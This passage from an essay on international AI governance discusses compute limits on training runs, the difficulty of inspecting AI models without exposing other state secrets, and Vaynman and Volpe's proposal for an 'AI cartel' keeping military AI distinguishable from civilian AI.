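Any monopoly depends on knowing that nobody is training a rival model in secret. The draft treaty would require permission for training runs above 10²⁷ computing operations. A million Nvidia H100 chips, working at about 40% of their theoretical speed, would take roughly a month to reach that limit. A site of that size would be hard to hide. But if better methods halved the computing needed each year, after three years an eighth as many chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to check smaller, more ordinary data centres.

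Another paper in the Forethought series proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to automate AI research, and encouraging uses such as forecasting. That would leave companies more freedom and give countries less reason to cheat, but inspectors would need to know what a model can do as well as how big it is. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible.

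In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that an agency like the IAEA wouldn't work for AI. Nuclear inspectors visit a fairly isolated industry and learn little about a country's other weapons. Inspectors checking an advanced AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the country uses it. If the same model served banks, factories and the air force, a thorough inspection would expose all of them. Vaynman and Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals too much.

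This objection applies strongly to inspecting what models do, but less to counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use, because these reveal much less. A treaty could therefore limit the size of training runs more easily than their purpose.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, rather than try to limit AI itself. Members would agree, for example, to run weapons systems on separate networks and distinct hardware, or to build in technical marks and safety features that outsiders could check. A country could then show that it had a certain weapon without revealing everything about its AI, and rivals would have less reason to treat every data centre as a threat.

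During the Cold War, for example, long-range missiles and rockets for launching satellites began as much the same technology. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. This made the two easy to tell apart, although nobody had planned it for arms control.

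Vaynman and Volpe think states would join the cartel because visible weapons deter enemies and because clear categories make later arms agreements possible. Companies might join to win better-paid government contracts, keep access to large markets, and get public help with the costs of compliance. Vaynman and Volpe don't think one dominant country could impose the rules, because AI is too widely spread, and they think an agreement between two countries would leave out too many other capable ones. The cartel would limit membership by capability rather than political system, because it would need China to work.

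The plan requires much less of governments than a shared AGI project would, and nobody would have to hand over a model. But a state that wanted to hide a weapon could leave the mark off it. The cartel would work best for aircraft, ships and missiles, which others can observe, and worst for cyber operations, where the same program can test a network or break into it.

Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the great powers will reach major advances at about the same time and that others will soon notice. Secret government reviews of unreleased models have already made the second assumption less likely to hold. If both assumptions hold, there is no sudden shift in power, and the main danger is suspicion, which a cartel could reduce. If one country is about to leap ahead, marks on weapons would not help its rivals much, because an AI system that does AI research doesn't have to be part of a weapon.
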